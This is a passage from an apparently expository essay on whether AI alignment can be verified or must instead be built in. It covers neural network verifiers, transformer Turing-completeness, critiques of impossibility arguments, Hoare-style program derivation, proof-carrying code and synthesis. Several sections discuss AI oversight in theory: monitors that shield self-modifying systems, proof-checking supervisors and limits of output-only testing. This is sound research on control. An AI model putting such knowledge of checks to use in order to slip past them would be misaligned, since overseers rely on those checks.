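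Approximate verifiers give up completeness for speed. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each node, layer by layer. It treats the ranges as unrelated, which can make the results wider than necessary. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, for example, the method puts x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, though the answer is always 0. The final range contains every true output, so the verifier is sound, but the range may be too wide to prove the property being checked.

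Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tried this on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region and returned no verdict on boxes covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents this as showing what a method gives up to be sound and fast, but the evidence is weak because her network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points. The claim may be false somewhere in the square, in which case even a perfect checker would not have certified it. An exact verifier could probably have settled the matter, since such tools were handling networks with 300 nodes in 2017.

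The leading tools now combine the two approaches. They compute approximate bounds, and where the bounds are too loose to decide, they split the problem into cases and try again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools, and α,β-CROWN, which works this way, came first. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. The 2026 benchmarks include the aircraft networks again, a transformer for images, and a network based on VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights.

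Network size alone does not determine how hard these problems are. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a region of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. A typical claim is that a classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular picture changes by at most a tiny amount. In such a small region, most nodes stay on or stay off throughout, so even a large network may need few splits. A small network over a wide region can be harder. A proof of such a claim also covers only that picture and its near neighbours. Nobody has a comparable claim about alignment for these tools to check, and writing one is a separate problem from proving it.

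Because Ladner and colleagues, who organise the competition, often do not know the right answer to a problem in advance, they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. When tools disagree, they require a concrete counterexample from any tool that reports a violation. They also point out that many verifiers analyse networks in exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a counterexample close to the boundary of a property can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

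For language models the results are much more limited. *BEAVER* (2025), which introduces a verifier of the same name, notes that researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible at that scale. The verifier makes the problem more manageable by handling one prompt at a time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible responses form a branching tree. BEAVER explores this tree and checks the responses it finds with an oracle, a function that judges whether a response is acceptable. If it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 70 per cent and unacceptable ones with 5 per cent, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 70 and 95 per cent, and further exploration can only narrow that range. With the same computing budget, BEAVER certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sound method based on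 random sampling did.

This guarantee applies to a real language model, but only for a single prompt. Covering all prompts this way would require repeating the work for each of the 10^5000 windows. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead translates transformers into simpler machines that mathematicians already understand well, though its subtitle (*Towards the Verification of Large Language Models*) suggests that this is an early step.

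### Transformers and agents with unlimited memory

The finite picture leaves out how people use language models. A model runs repeatedly, each time adding a token to a text that may outgrow its context window. An agent (a model that a program calls in a loop and allows to take actions) can also write files and run code. Many researchers have claimed that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every computable function, some transformer computes it. If that were true of deployed systems, Rice's theorem would apply to them as a class.

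Cui and colleagues object that many of these proofs assume either a context window that lengthens with the input or numbers whose precision increases as the text gets longer. Such a proof describes a series of ever-larger transformers rather than the single transformer a company deploys.

Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one transformer, with fixed weights and fixed precision, can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right program. But its context window has to grow with the memory the computation needs. By the criterion that Cui and colleagues propose, a transformer with a longer window is a different machine, so this result does not show that a deployed model with a fixed window is Turing-complete.

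What a fixed transformer can do over many runs depends on the *context manager*, the ordinary software that decides which part of the text to put into the window next. Cui and colleagues compare several kinds:

| How the system handles text that outgrows the window | Memory available for computing |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | Constant, however long the input |
| Reads from the front of the text, drops a token there and adds the new one at the end | Proportional to the length of the input |
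| Calls outside tools that can run any program | Unlimited, so the system is Turing-complete |

A system with constant memory has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle trace every path between them, even for inputs of unlimited length. If memory is proportional to the length of the input, each input fixes the amount of memory, so a checker can settle inputs one at a time. But a claim about inputs of every length can still be undecidable, as with the strange adder, because the system can run some T for as long as its memory allows and misbehave only if T halts.

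A transformer with a tool that runs arbitrary code and has unlimited storage is Turing-complete, even if the transformer alone is not, as Cui and colleagues point out. Rice's theorem then covers the class of all such agents, so no algorithm can sort them into aligned and misaligned without error. Real agents have limited storage and time, so this too is an idealisation, but the same idealisation makes the theorem useful for ordinary software.

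Even so, the undecidability comes from the tool, and developers write the software around the tool. If a user asks an agent to run a program and send an email when it finishes, nobody can predict for every possible program whether the email will be sent. But a developer who wants an agent that never sends emails can leave out the email function and close off the network connection, then use the surrounding code to prove that the agent can't send them, without knowing anything about the weights. Guarantees about what the agent will do with the tools it does have are much harder to get, and they also depend on the neural network.

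### A checker that can read the weights

Agarwal argues that no checker of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the network's size. She bases this on two barriers that she considers independent. The semantic barrier combines the NP-completeness result with Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. She acknowledges that deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, so only the NP-completeness part applies to them. The statistical barrier is that a checker with limited time can examine only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere.

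Agarwal's example lets us test the statistical barrier by hand. A system has a single weight, θ, between 0 and 1. It receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal counts it as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that interval can't tell them apart.

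A checker that can read the weight θ doesn't need to try any inputs. It compares θ with 0.05 in one step and is always right, so in this example it is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's definitions allow this checker, since they give it the system itself and measure its running time against the size of θ. But her proof implicitly excludes it. She argues that a checker must reach the same verdict on two systems that respond identically to every query, which is true only if the checker has access to nothing but the responses.

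In this example, a checker that can only query the system still does well if it bases its queries on the specification. The system outputs 1 on the input 0.05 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so a single query gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ equal to 0.05. Agarwal's calculation of how many aligned systems a checker must miss depends on placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned in a gap between the queries after the checker has fixed them, but a real checker has the specification before it starts.

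The argument that the two barriers are independent has a similar flaw. Agarwal supposes that P = NP, so that NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, and imagines a checker that is sound, complete and tractable. She then says that the statistical barrier still makes the checker incomplete, which contradicts her assumption. If P = NP, a checker could read a ReLU network's weights and settle any linear claim about it in polynomial time.

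The statistical barrier applies to anyone who has access only to a system's outputs, such as a customer who uses a company's model over the internet. It also applies to most published safety figures. Agarwal cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on an internal set of test prompts, so the figure guarantees nothing about other prompts. For a developer who has the weights, the remaining barrier is the amount of computation needed to verify the hardest networks exactly. A network trained to be easy to verify may need less.

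### All finite machines and one machine

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that real computers are finite but argues that undecidability is still a problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic makes statements about "every object" or "some object", and a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them. A finite structure can describe a computer with limited memory running for a limited time. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. He uses this conclusion against Melo and colleagues, who hoped to avoid undecidability by restricting AI to machines that always halt.

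He grants that for any one fixed finite structure, exhaustive search decides whether a safety property holds. This covers the case a developer usually faces, which is one system on known hardware. He wants more because a system that modifies itself may turn into any of many configurations, and a guarantee has to cover whichever comes next. But a particular system can reach only some of all the finite structures, and some claims about infinitely many finite machines can be proved. For example, adding column by column works for numbers of any length, because each column produces the right digit and carry as long as the column before it did. That argument covers a different finite circuit for every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every statement, but it doesn't rule out proofs of particular statements, just as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular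 programs.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite environment can take a very large amount of computation. He compares it to chess, which is finite but has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to examine. He says this hardness applies to the worst specifications, not to all of them. For a single machine, then, the obstacle in his result is again the amount of computation.

His more ambitious argument concerns self-modification, which he represents as a rule, Φ, that takes a program's text and returns the text of its next version. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ changes that program's safety status. He states as a corollary that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. From this he infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can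 have a lasting certificate.

The corollary does not follow, as his own example shows. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input, and let Φ replace any program with one that answers no input except possibly 0. If the current version is known to be safe, the next version never is, so a checker that always outputs "safety will be lost" is always right. Since Φ makes safe programs unsafe and leaves unsafe ones unsafe, the undecidable part of the example is whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with, but the corollary assumes that the current version is known to be safe.

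One of the theorem's conditions also fits real systems badly. Gumbau Mezquita requires that the next version's behaviour depend only on the current version's behaviour, but real self-modification changes code or weights. Two networks with identical outputs but different weights can behave differently after the same further training, so training does not meet his condition.

A system can also keep a guarantee while it changes. For example, a program might add numbers and also answer general-knowledge questions from a table, which gains one entry every night while the code that adds stays the same. The program's behaviour keeps changing, but the proof that it adds correctly stays valid. Gumbau Mezquita allows for something like this when he discusses *shielding*, in which a rigid monitor surrounds the system. He writes that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict Φ to a small fixed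 set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. This leaves many possible designs between a frozen system and one that can rewrite itself without limit.

He considers whether one advanced AI could supervise another and concludes that this only moves the problem up a level. He thinks an adequate supervisor must be able to represent everything its subject can do, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. Yet he also describes *proof-carrying code*, in which the system must supply a proof of safety before it acts, and says that the verifier stays fast and tractable. A supervisor that only checks proofs doesn't have to be as capable as the system that finds them.

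Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that look at a finite number of outputs at each stage and approve a program if those outputs look right. For any such verifier, there is a series of unsafe programs that it approves at every stage. The programs behave well on the inputs that the verifier inspects and badly elsewhere. This is a limit on testing, like Agarwal's statistical barrier, and it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code.

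The conditions of the self-modification theorem don't depend on how the first version was made. If the theorem ruled out lasting certificates for trained systems, it would also rule them out for a system that engineers built together with a proof and then allowed to rewrite itself freely. Defenders of building therefore can't use it only against checking. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI might keep its goals through many rewrites if it proved each one valid first, which is a form of proof-carrying code. According to Gumbau Mezquita, such a system loses some safe actions because their proofs are too complex for the verifier to accept. A trained system that had to prove its changes safe would lose some safe actions for the same reason.

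## How programs are constructed with proofs

Rice's theorem does not rule out premise 3, that engineers can construct software together with its proof, but it provides no method for doing this. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed one in 1968, and programmers now have tools that help them follow it step by step.

### Dijkstra's proposal

In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Dijkstra observed that other researchers started with a finished algorithm and a specification and tried to prove that the algorithm met it. He instead started with the specification and derived an algorithm from it. He thought this would be more useful in practice, since programmers usually have to write the algorithm as well.

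His example was a pair of processes that share a storage area called a buffer. A producer adds portions of data to the buffer and a consumer removes them. The consumer must never try to remove a portion when the buffer is empty. Dijkstra used n for the number of portions in the buffer, so the requirement became that n must always be at least 0. Adding a portion raises n by 1, which can't break the requirement. Removing one lowers n by 1, which is safe only if n was at least 1 beforehand. He therefore knew that the consumer had to wait before a removal whenever n was 0, and that no other step needed protection. He worked this out by asking what a proof would require, before he had written the code for waiting.

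Dijkstra stressed how much mathematical invention it takes to derive a program, and admitted that some early readers felt his final program still came out of a magician's box.

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra argued that because testing cannot show that no bugs are left, only a convincing proof can greatly raise confidence in a program. He thought that writing a program first and proving it afterwards only adds to the work, so he advised programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". He also wanted them never to write a loop without proving that it ends and stating its *invariant*, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats.

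### Hoare triples and refinement rules

Building a program this way requires a notation for claims about its pieces, which Tony Hoare supplied in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A *Hoare triple*, now written {P} S {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a piece of program S and a postcondition Q. It means that if P is true before S runs, then S finishes and Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2023) uses this meaning, called total correctness. Hoare's original triples had a weaker meaning, called partial correctness, which is that if P is true before S runs and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

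A builder begins with a triple in which S is a hole. Each *refinement rule* fills a hole with a statement, which may contain smaller holes, and creates an obligation, a claim that the builder must prove before using the rule. The construction is finished when no holes remain. If the builder has met every obligation, the finished program satisfies the original triple. The main rules, adapted from the list that Runge and colleagues give, are:

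| What fills the hole in {P} S {Q} | What the builder must prove |
|---|---|
| An assignment, x := E | P implies Q with E written in place of x |
| A sequence, S1 and then S2 | {P} S1 {M} and {M} S2 {Q}, for some intermediate condition M |
| A choice, S1 if G1 is true or S2 if G2 is true | P implies that G1 or G2 is true; {P and G1} S1 {Q}; {P and G2} S2 {Q} |
| A loop that repeats S1 while G is true | P implies the invariant I; I and "not G" together imply Q; {I and G} S1 {I}; each pass lowers a whole number V, which never falls below 0 |

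The assignment rule works backwards. For x > 5 to be true after x := x + 1, the condition x + 1 > 5 must be true beforehand.

The choice rule can expose a bug that testers might miss. Suppose a program should store the larger of x and y in m. The builder could use m := x if x ≥ y, and m := y if y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions is always true, and in each case m ends up with the right value. If the builder had written x > y and y > x instead, the program would fail the first obligation, that at least one condition is always true, because neither is true when x equals y. Hoare's 1969 paper had no rule for choice. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), Dijkstra built choices and loops from statements with conditions attached, called guards, and allowed more than one guard to be true at once. When x equals y, the computer may take either branch,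 and the proof covers both.

The loop rule needs an invariant because we generally can't know in advance how many times a loop will run. If the invariant is true at the start and each pass keeps it true, it is true after any number of passes. The whole number V, called the *variant*, shows that the loop ends, because each pass lowers V and it can't keep decreasing without falling below 0.

### Deriving a division program

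Suppose we want to divide a by b, giving a quotient q and a remainder r, on a machine that has no division instruction. The specification for whole numbers is:

- **Precondition:** a ≥ 0 and b > 0.
- **Postcondition:** a = q × b + r, and r ≥ 0, and r < b.

We also have to forbid the program from changing a or b. Otherwise it could set a, q and r to 0 and b to 1, which makes the postcondition true without dividing anything. *Re-CorC-ing KeY*, by Bordis, Cleophas and colleagues, handles this with a *frame*, a list of the variables a program may change. Here, the frame contains only q and r.

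**The invariant.** The postcondition has three parts. Setting q to 0 and r to a makes a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0 true immediately, but r < b may still be false. We can therefore keep the two easy parts as the invariant and use a loop to achieve r < b. The invariant is:

> a = q × b + r, and r ≥ 0.

Applying the sequence rule with the invariant as the intermediate condition leaves two holes in the program. The first must make the invariant true, and the second must get from the invariant to the postcondition.

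We start by filling the first hole with q := 0 and r := a. Following the assignment rule, we substitute 0 for q and a for r in the invariant, which gives a = 0 × b + a and a ≥ 0. The equation is true by arithmetic, and the precondition guarantees a ≥ 0.

We fill the second hole with a loop. The loop should stop when r < b, so its guard is r ≥ b. When it stops, the invariant is still true and r < b. Together these are the postcondition.

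Each pass through the loop body must bring r closer to being less than b, so we subtract b from r. This lowers q × b + r by b, so we add 1 to q to compensate. The body is therefore r := r − b followed by q := q + 1. We must prove that if the invariant and the guard hold before the body runs, the invariant holds afterward. By the assignment rule, this requires a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0 to hold beforehand. The right-hand side of the equation simplifies to q × b + r, which equals a by the invariant, and the inequality is equivalent to the guard, r ≥ b.

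To prove that the loop terminates, we choose r as the variant. Each pass lowers r by b, which is at least 1, and the invariant keeps r from falling below 0, so the loop runs at most a times. The proof fails if b is 0, because subtracting 0 does not lower r.

The finished program is:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1
```

With a = 17 and b = 5, it runs as follows:

| Passes completed | q | r | q × b + r | Is r ≥ b? |
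|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | No, so the loop stops |

So 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2. The trace shows that the program works for this one pair of numbers, while the proof covers every pair that meets the precondition.

### Writing the program first

Hoare used the same program in 1969 but worked in the opposite order, presenting it complete and then giving a formal proof. Each of the proof's twelve lines was an axiom, a simple fact of arithmetic or a consequence of earlier lines. The proof relied on the same equation, a = q × b + r, but Hoare didn't need to add r ≥ 0 because he assumed that all his variables were nonnegative. He didn't prove termination, and his precondition allowed b to be 0. When b is 0, the program runs forever, so it never gives a wrong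 answer and his triple is still true.

Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives a version of the program for Why3, a tool that turns an annotated program into proof obligations and passes them to automatic provers. The annotations state the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the variant r. Filliâtre also reproduces Hoare's original proof, which must be labelled "diverges" because it doesn't show that the program stops.

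Whether the program or the proof comes first, the obligations are the same. The difference is in where the invariant comes from. In the derivation, we had the invariant before we had a loop. In *post-hoc verification*, the engineers' name for checking a finished program, somebody has to find an invariant that fits a loop that already exists. That is easy for Hoare's program because the invariant is part of the postcondition. But a programmer might equally have written this:

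```
p := 0
q := 0
while p + b ≤ a:
    p := p + b
    q := q + 1
r := a − p
```

This program is also correct, but the specification doesn't mention p. A verifier has to work out that p always equals q × b and never exceeds a. The programmer probably knew this, but the code doesn't record it. The verifier could ask the programmer, look for a pattern in a few runs, or use a tool that guesses invariants and tests them. An invariant can also be too weak to prove the program correct. For example, p ≤ a is true after every pass, but it gives no information about q.

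*Correct by construction* (2018) recounts that programmers found Hoare's method difficult to use in practice. Runge and colleagues attribute much of the tedium of post-hoc verification to programs written without the proof in mind, which then have to be verified by trial and error. They also acknowledge that the rules of construction allow only one small step at a time and require special tools. One of their remedies is a rule that lets the builder fill a hole with a whole block of ordinary code and then prove that the block meets its own precondition and postcondition. In their example, which finds the largest number in a list, a single block replaces three applications of the older rules.

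A builder could use this rule to fill the original hole with the entire program, which would be post-hoc verification. So building and checking differ in how much code people write between proofs. Bordis and colleagues designed their tool, CorC 2.0, so that developers can mix the two methods in one project. In three case studies of their own, they proved more pieces of code correct with CorC 2.0 than with post-hoc verification using the same underlying prover, sometimes with less effort.

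### How a proof travels with a program

Someone who receives a finished program usually hasn't seen the builder's proof that it is correct. The builder can supply a *certificate*, which is extra information, such as a proof, that lets a simple checker quickly confirm a property of the program.

The most familiar certificates are types. A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "text", on the values in a program, and many compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) reject a program whose labels don't fit together. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) proposes a compiler that extends this idea to many other properties and checks them while the programmer is still writing. Its simplest check is of units of measurement. It represents each unit as a list of exponents, so a newton is kilograms to the power 1, metres to the power 1 and seconds to the power −2.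 Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and subtracting one from another requires the two lists to match. The compiler therefore accepts F − m × a, where F is a force, m a mass and a an acceleration, but rejects F − m × v, where v is a velocity, because the exponents of seconds differ. It can always decide whether units match, since the check reduces to equations in whole numbers that it can solve. But it would also accept F − 2 × m × a, which has the right units and is probably a mistake.

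At the next level, the compiler generates arithmetic obligations automatically. For example, if a program adds up at most 1,000 numbers, none larger than 1,000,000 in size, the total can't exceed 1,000,000,000, so it fits in a standard 32-bit memory cell. If the compiler can't find such a bound within its work limit, it reports what is missing. It won't produce machine code while any required obligation remains unproved, so some programs whose totals would fit will fail to compile. More complicated properties rely on theorems that experts prove once and store in a library, and the hardest still need input from the programmer. Haynes describes a design and a way to assess its coverage and the resources it needs, which is not yet evidence that the approach works on large programs.

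Many important properties are too complicated for types. Programmers can prove these with a *proof assistant*, such as Rocq (formerly called Coq), which is software for writing proofs in a formal language. A small component called the *kernel* checks every step of the finished proof, in the same way whether a person, a search program or an AI system wrote it. A bug in the rest of the software can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

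*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems did research and engineering while a kernel checked every mathematical claim. It reports that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust, and that the kernel made development at that speed usable.

A kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it is what they wanted. Hoare pointed out that a proof about a program's text holds for the running program only if the compiler and the hardware are correct too.

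### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied certificates to a situation in which one computer, the host, receives machine code from a supplier it does not trust. The process has four steps:

1. The host publishes a *safety policy*, which states precisely what foreign code may do, such as which parts of memory it may read.
2. The supplier writes the code, including invariants for its loops, and computes from it a logical formula called the *verification condition*. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. The supplier proves it and attaches the proof to the code.
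3. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the proof is valid, the host can run the code as often as it likes without monitoring it.

Because of step 3, the host doesn't need to know who sent the code. If somebody alters the code on the way, the host will usually compute a different formula, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still works, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature shows only who approved the code, and Necula noted that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

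In one of Necula's examples, the supplier wrote and hand-optimised a function in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, to add up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and that if it finishes, its result is an integer. It doesn't show that the integer is the right sum, so a function that always returned 0 would also pass. Such proofs let code run fast without loss of safety. Necula also proved the safety of packet filters, small programs that decide which network data an application receives. They ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a popular system that interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran.

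Necula wrote that a simple version of the proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code. The host must trust the checker, the policy, and the program that computes the verification condition. Earlier versions of proof-carrying code also built the rules about types into the logic, so the host had to trust them without proof. Appel and Felty (1999) reduced what the host has to trust by having the supplier prove those rules from a general logic before using them.

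The supplier does most of the work. Necula found simple rules for producing the invariants his type-safety policy needed, but he called finding invariants in general very difficult. He noted that the supplier can make the proof easier by changing the code, for example by adding a check that an item's position lies within a list before the code reads the item. He also suggested that compilers could produce a proof along with the machine code.

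### How a proof avoids Rice's theorem

The checker that Rice's theorem rules out receives only a program. A proof checker also receives a proof, and decides whether it is a valid proof that the program meets its specification. This is decidable because a proof is a finite text, and each line must either match the pattern of an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. If the proof system is sound, a program with a valid proof is correct, but a program whose proof is rejected may still be correct.

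For example, the program Q from the proof of Rice's theorem adds correctly if and only if T halts on x. Someone who wants the checker to accept Q as an adder has to supply a proof that T halts on x. If T halts, a complete record of its run is such a proof. If it doesn't, Q is not an adder and no valid proof exists. In both cases, the checker only has to check the proof it is given, not work out whether T halts.

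However, the checker also refuses some correct programs, such as the strange adder described earlier when its T never halts but the proof system can't prove it. Having the checker try every possible text as a proof wouldn't solve this. It would find a valid proof if there was one, but otherwise it would search forever. Whether a proof exists is still undecidable, but a builder can usually avoid the search by choosing a program that works for a reason the builder already understands.

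Rejecting a program for lack of a proof often does no harm, because another program with the same behaviour has an easy proof. If an unusual addition program can't be proved correct, a programmer can use one that adds column by column. In 1972 Dijkstra told programmers that they could restrict themselves to intellectually manageable programs, since these still included realistic programs for any problem that an algorithm can solve.

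This is not strictly true if "manageable" means that a chosen sound proof system can prove the program always halts. Suppose we number all the programs that take and return whole numbers and that the system proves halt on every input. Define F(n) as one more than the output of the nth program on the input n. An algorithm can compute F, because every program on the list halts. But F differs from the nth program on the input n, so no program on the list computes F. The system therefore cannot prove that any program for F always halts. F is artificial, and the argument gives no reason to think that this limit affects any function people need.

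The result of a proof check also doesn't depend on whether the program or the proof came first. The Necula example shows that a supplier can optimise code by hand and still certify it. Someone verifying a finished program, including a trained network, can therefore get around Rice's theorem in the same way if they can find a proof. Builders have an advantage because they can reject any design whose proof looks difficult and pick another, while a verifier who may not alter the program has to find a proof for that program or give up.

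## Whether building is easier than checking in theory

The argument for building treats the builder's freedom to choose an easily proved design as a difference between building and checking. However, part of it is a difference between a case that somebody chose and a case that could be anything, and both kinds of case can arise in both activities:

| | Checking | Building |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary case** | Someone supplies any program and any specification. No algorithm always gives the right verdict. | Someone supplies any specification. No algorithm always produces a program that meets it, even when such a program exists. |
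| **Chosen case** | The program works for a reason the checker knows, or it comes with a proof. Checking is often easy. | The builder picks a program that they can prove correct. Building is often easy, as with the division program. |

The argument compares checking an arbitrary program with building a chosen one. These tasks differ enormously in difficulty, but the comparison changes both the task and how the program is selected. To tell whether building is itself easier, we have to compare it with checking in the same kind of case.

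### Building from an arbitrary specification

Let T be a program that takes no input, and suppose the specification is "output the number of steps T takes to halt". If T halts after 4,812 steps, a one-line program that outputs 4,812 meets the specification. If T never halts, no such number exists, so no program can meet it. An algorithm that could decide whether any given specification can be met would therefore solve the halting problem.

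A builder who doesn't know this in advance can still write a program that runs T, counts the steps and outputs the count when T stops. This program meets the specification whenever any program does, but the builder can't promise that it will ever give an answer.

Other specifications rule out a general building method even though some program always meets them. One example is "output 1 if the Turing machine T halts and 0 if it does not". For every T, either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 is correct. Suppose an algorithm could produce a correct program for every specification that has one. We could give it this specification for any T and run the resulting program to learn whether T halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

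We can turn any yes-or-no question into a specification in this way, including "does program R meet specification S?", so a perfect builder would also be a perfect checker. A builder with a perfect checker could go through all possible programs, shortest first, and stop at the first one the checker approved, but this search would never end if no program met the specification. So for arbitrary cases, building is at least as hard as checking.

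Like Rice's theorem, these results are about a single algorithm that has to work in every case, so they don't prevent an engineer from building a program that meets one particular specification.

### Synthesis and model checking

Theorists can compare building and checking more precisely for systems with a finite number of possible states, because they have worked out how much computation each task needs. Much of this research is about *reactive* systems, such as hardware circuits and device drivers, which keep responding to events instead of producing one answer and stopping.

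Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. Either client can send a request at any moment, and the arbiter gives out grants. The specification has three parts:

- The arbiter never gives both clients a grant at the same moment.
- Whenever client 1 sends a request, client 1 gets a grant at that moment or later.
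- Whenever client 2 sends a request, client 2 gets a grant at that moment or later.

Engineers can write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Model checking* takes a finished system and a temporal-logic formula and checks whether every possible run satisfies the formula. *Synthesis* takes only the formula and either produces a system that satisfies it or reports that no system can. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977. In a 2009 talk, *Synthesis of Programs from Temporal Property Specifications*, he asked, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?"

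Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses which requests to send and the system chooses which grants to give. A strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does is a correct arbiter. One such strategy ignores the requests and alternates grants between the two clients. Finkbeiner points out that this meets the specification, which doesn't require each grant to follow a request.

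A specification can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to implement. Suppose the arbiter had to give a grant exactly when a request would arrive at the next moment. Some sequences of requests and grants fit this rule, but no system can guarantee it without foreseeing the requests. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) describes such specifications as requiring clairvoyance.

**How hard checking is.** In 1985, Sistla and Clarke showed that model checking is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic, the most common kind of temporal logic (cited as well known in Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002, *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*). This means that an algorithm can do it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and that it is among the hardest problems that can be solved within that limit. In practice, the time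 grows in proportion to the size of the system and at most exponentially with the length of the formula.

Synthesis from the same logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, a result that goes back to Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989). In the worst case, the time grows roughly like 2^(2^n), where n measures the length of the formula. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion, and for n = 10 it has 309 digits. Pnueli explained in a 2006 talk where the two exponents come from. The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts the runs of the system that satisfy the formula. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may have several possible moves at each step. Since the game needs a definite position after every move, the algorithm then converts the automaton into one that never has a choice, which can make it exponentially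 larger again.

So in the worst case, building is harder than checking. Mathematicians have proved this, whereas they only believe that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Any problem that needs only polynomial memory can be solved in exponential time, but some problems in 2EXPTIME take longer.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Synthesis of Trigger Properties*, consider the comparison between synthesis and checking misleading, because the time for synthesis is measured against the size of the formula alone, while the time for checking is measured against the size of the formula and the system together. Rosner proved in 1992 that for some formulas, every system that satisfies them is at least doubly exponentially larger than the formula. Checking such a system therefore takes doubly exponential time in the size of the formula, as building it does.

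Their objection is correct for formulas that need enormous systems. When a small system would be enough, a person who is given one can check it with fairly little computation, but a person who starts from the formula may not know that a small system exists. That person could model-check every system below a certain size, one at a time. This needs little more memory than checking a single system, because they can reuse the same memory for each candidate, but it may take much longer. Finkbeiner describes a practical method based on the same size limit, called *bounded synthesis*.

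Kupferman and Vardi also doubt that the worst case explains why engineers rarely use synthesis, because verification tools with even worse theoretical limits work well on many real problems. They put more blame on complicated algorithms and on the assumption that engineers have a complete list of requirements at the start, when requirements actually change as the work proceeds. Researchers have made synthesis more practical by restricting the formulas that engineers may write, which in the table is a move from arbitrary specifications to chosen ones. Finkbeiner cites an arbiter for an industrial on-chip communication standard and a driver for an Intel network controller as early successes, but he considers the performance of existing algorithms far from satisfactory.

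The gap between building and checking is even wider for distributed systems, where each part sees only some of the inputs. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that synthesis for such systems is undecidable. Finkbeiner notes that this holds even for two independent processes, such as two that must cooperate while each sees only its own client's requests. Checking a finished pair is still decidable, because two finite-state processes together make one finite-state system. A builder could model-check every possible pair in turn and would eventually find a correct one if it existed, but no algorithm can recognize every case in which none exists.

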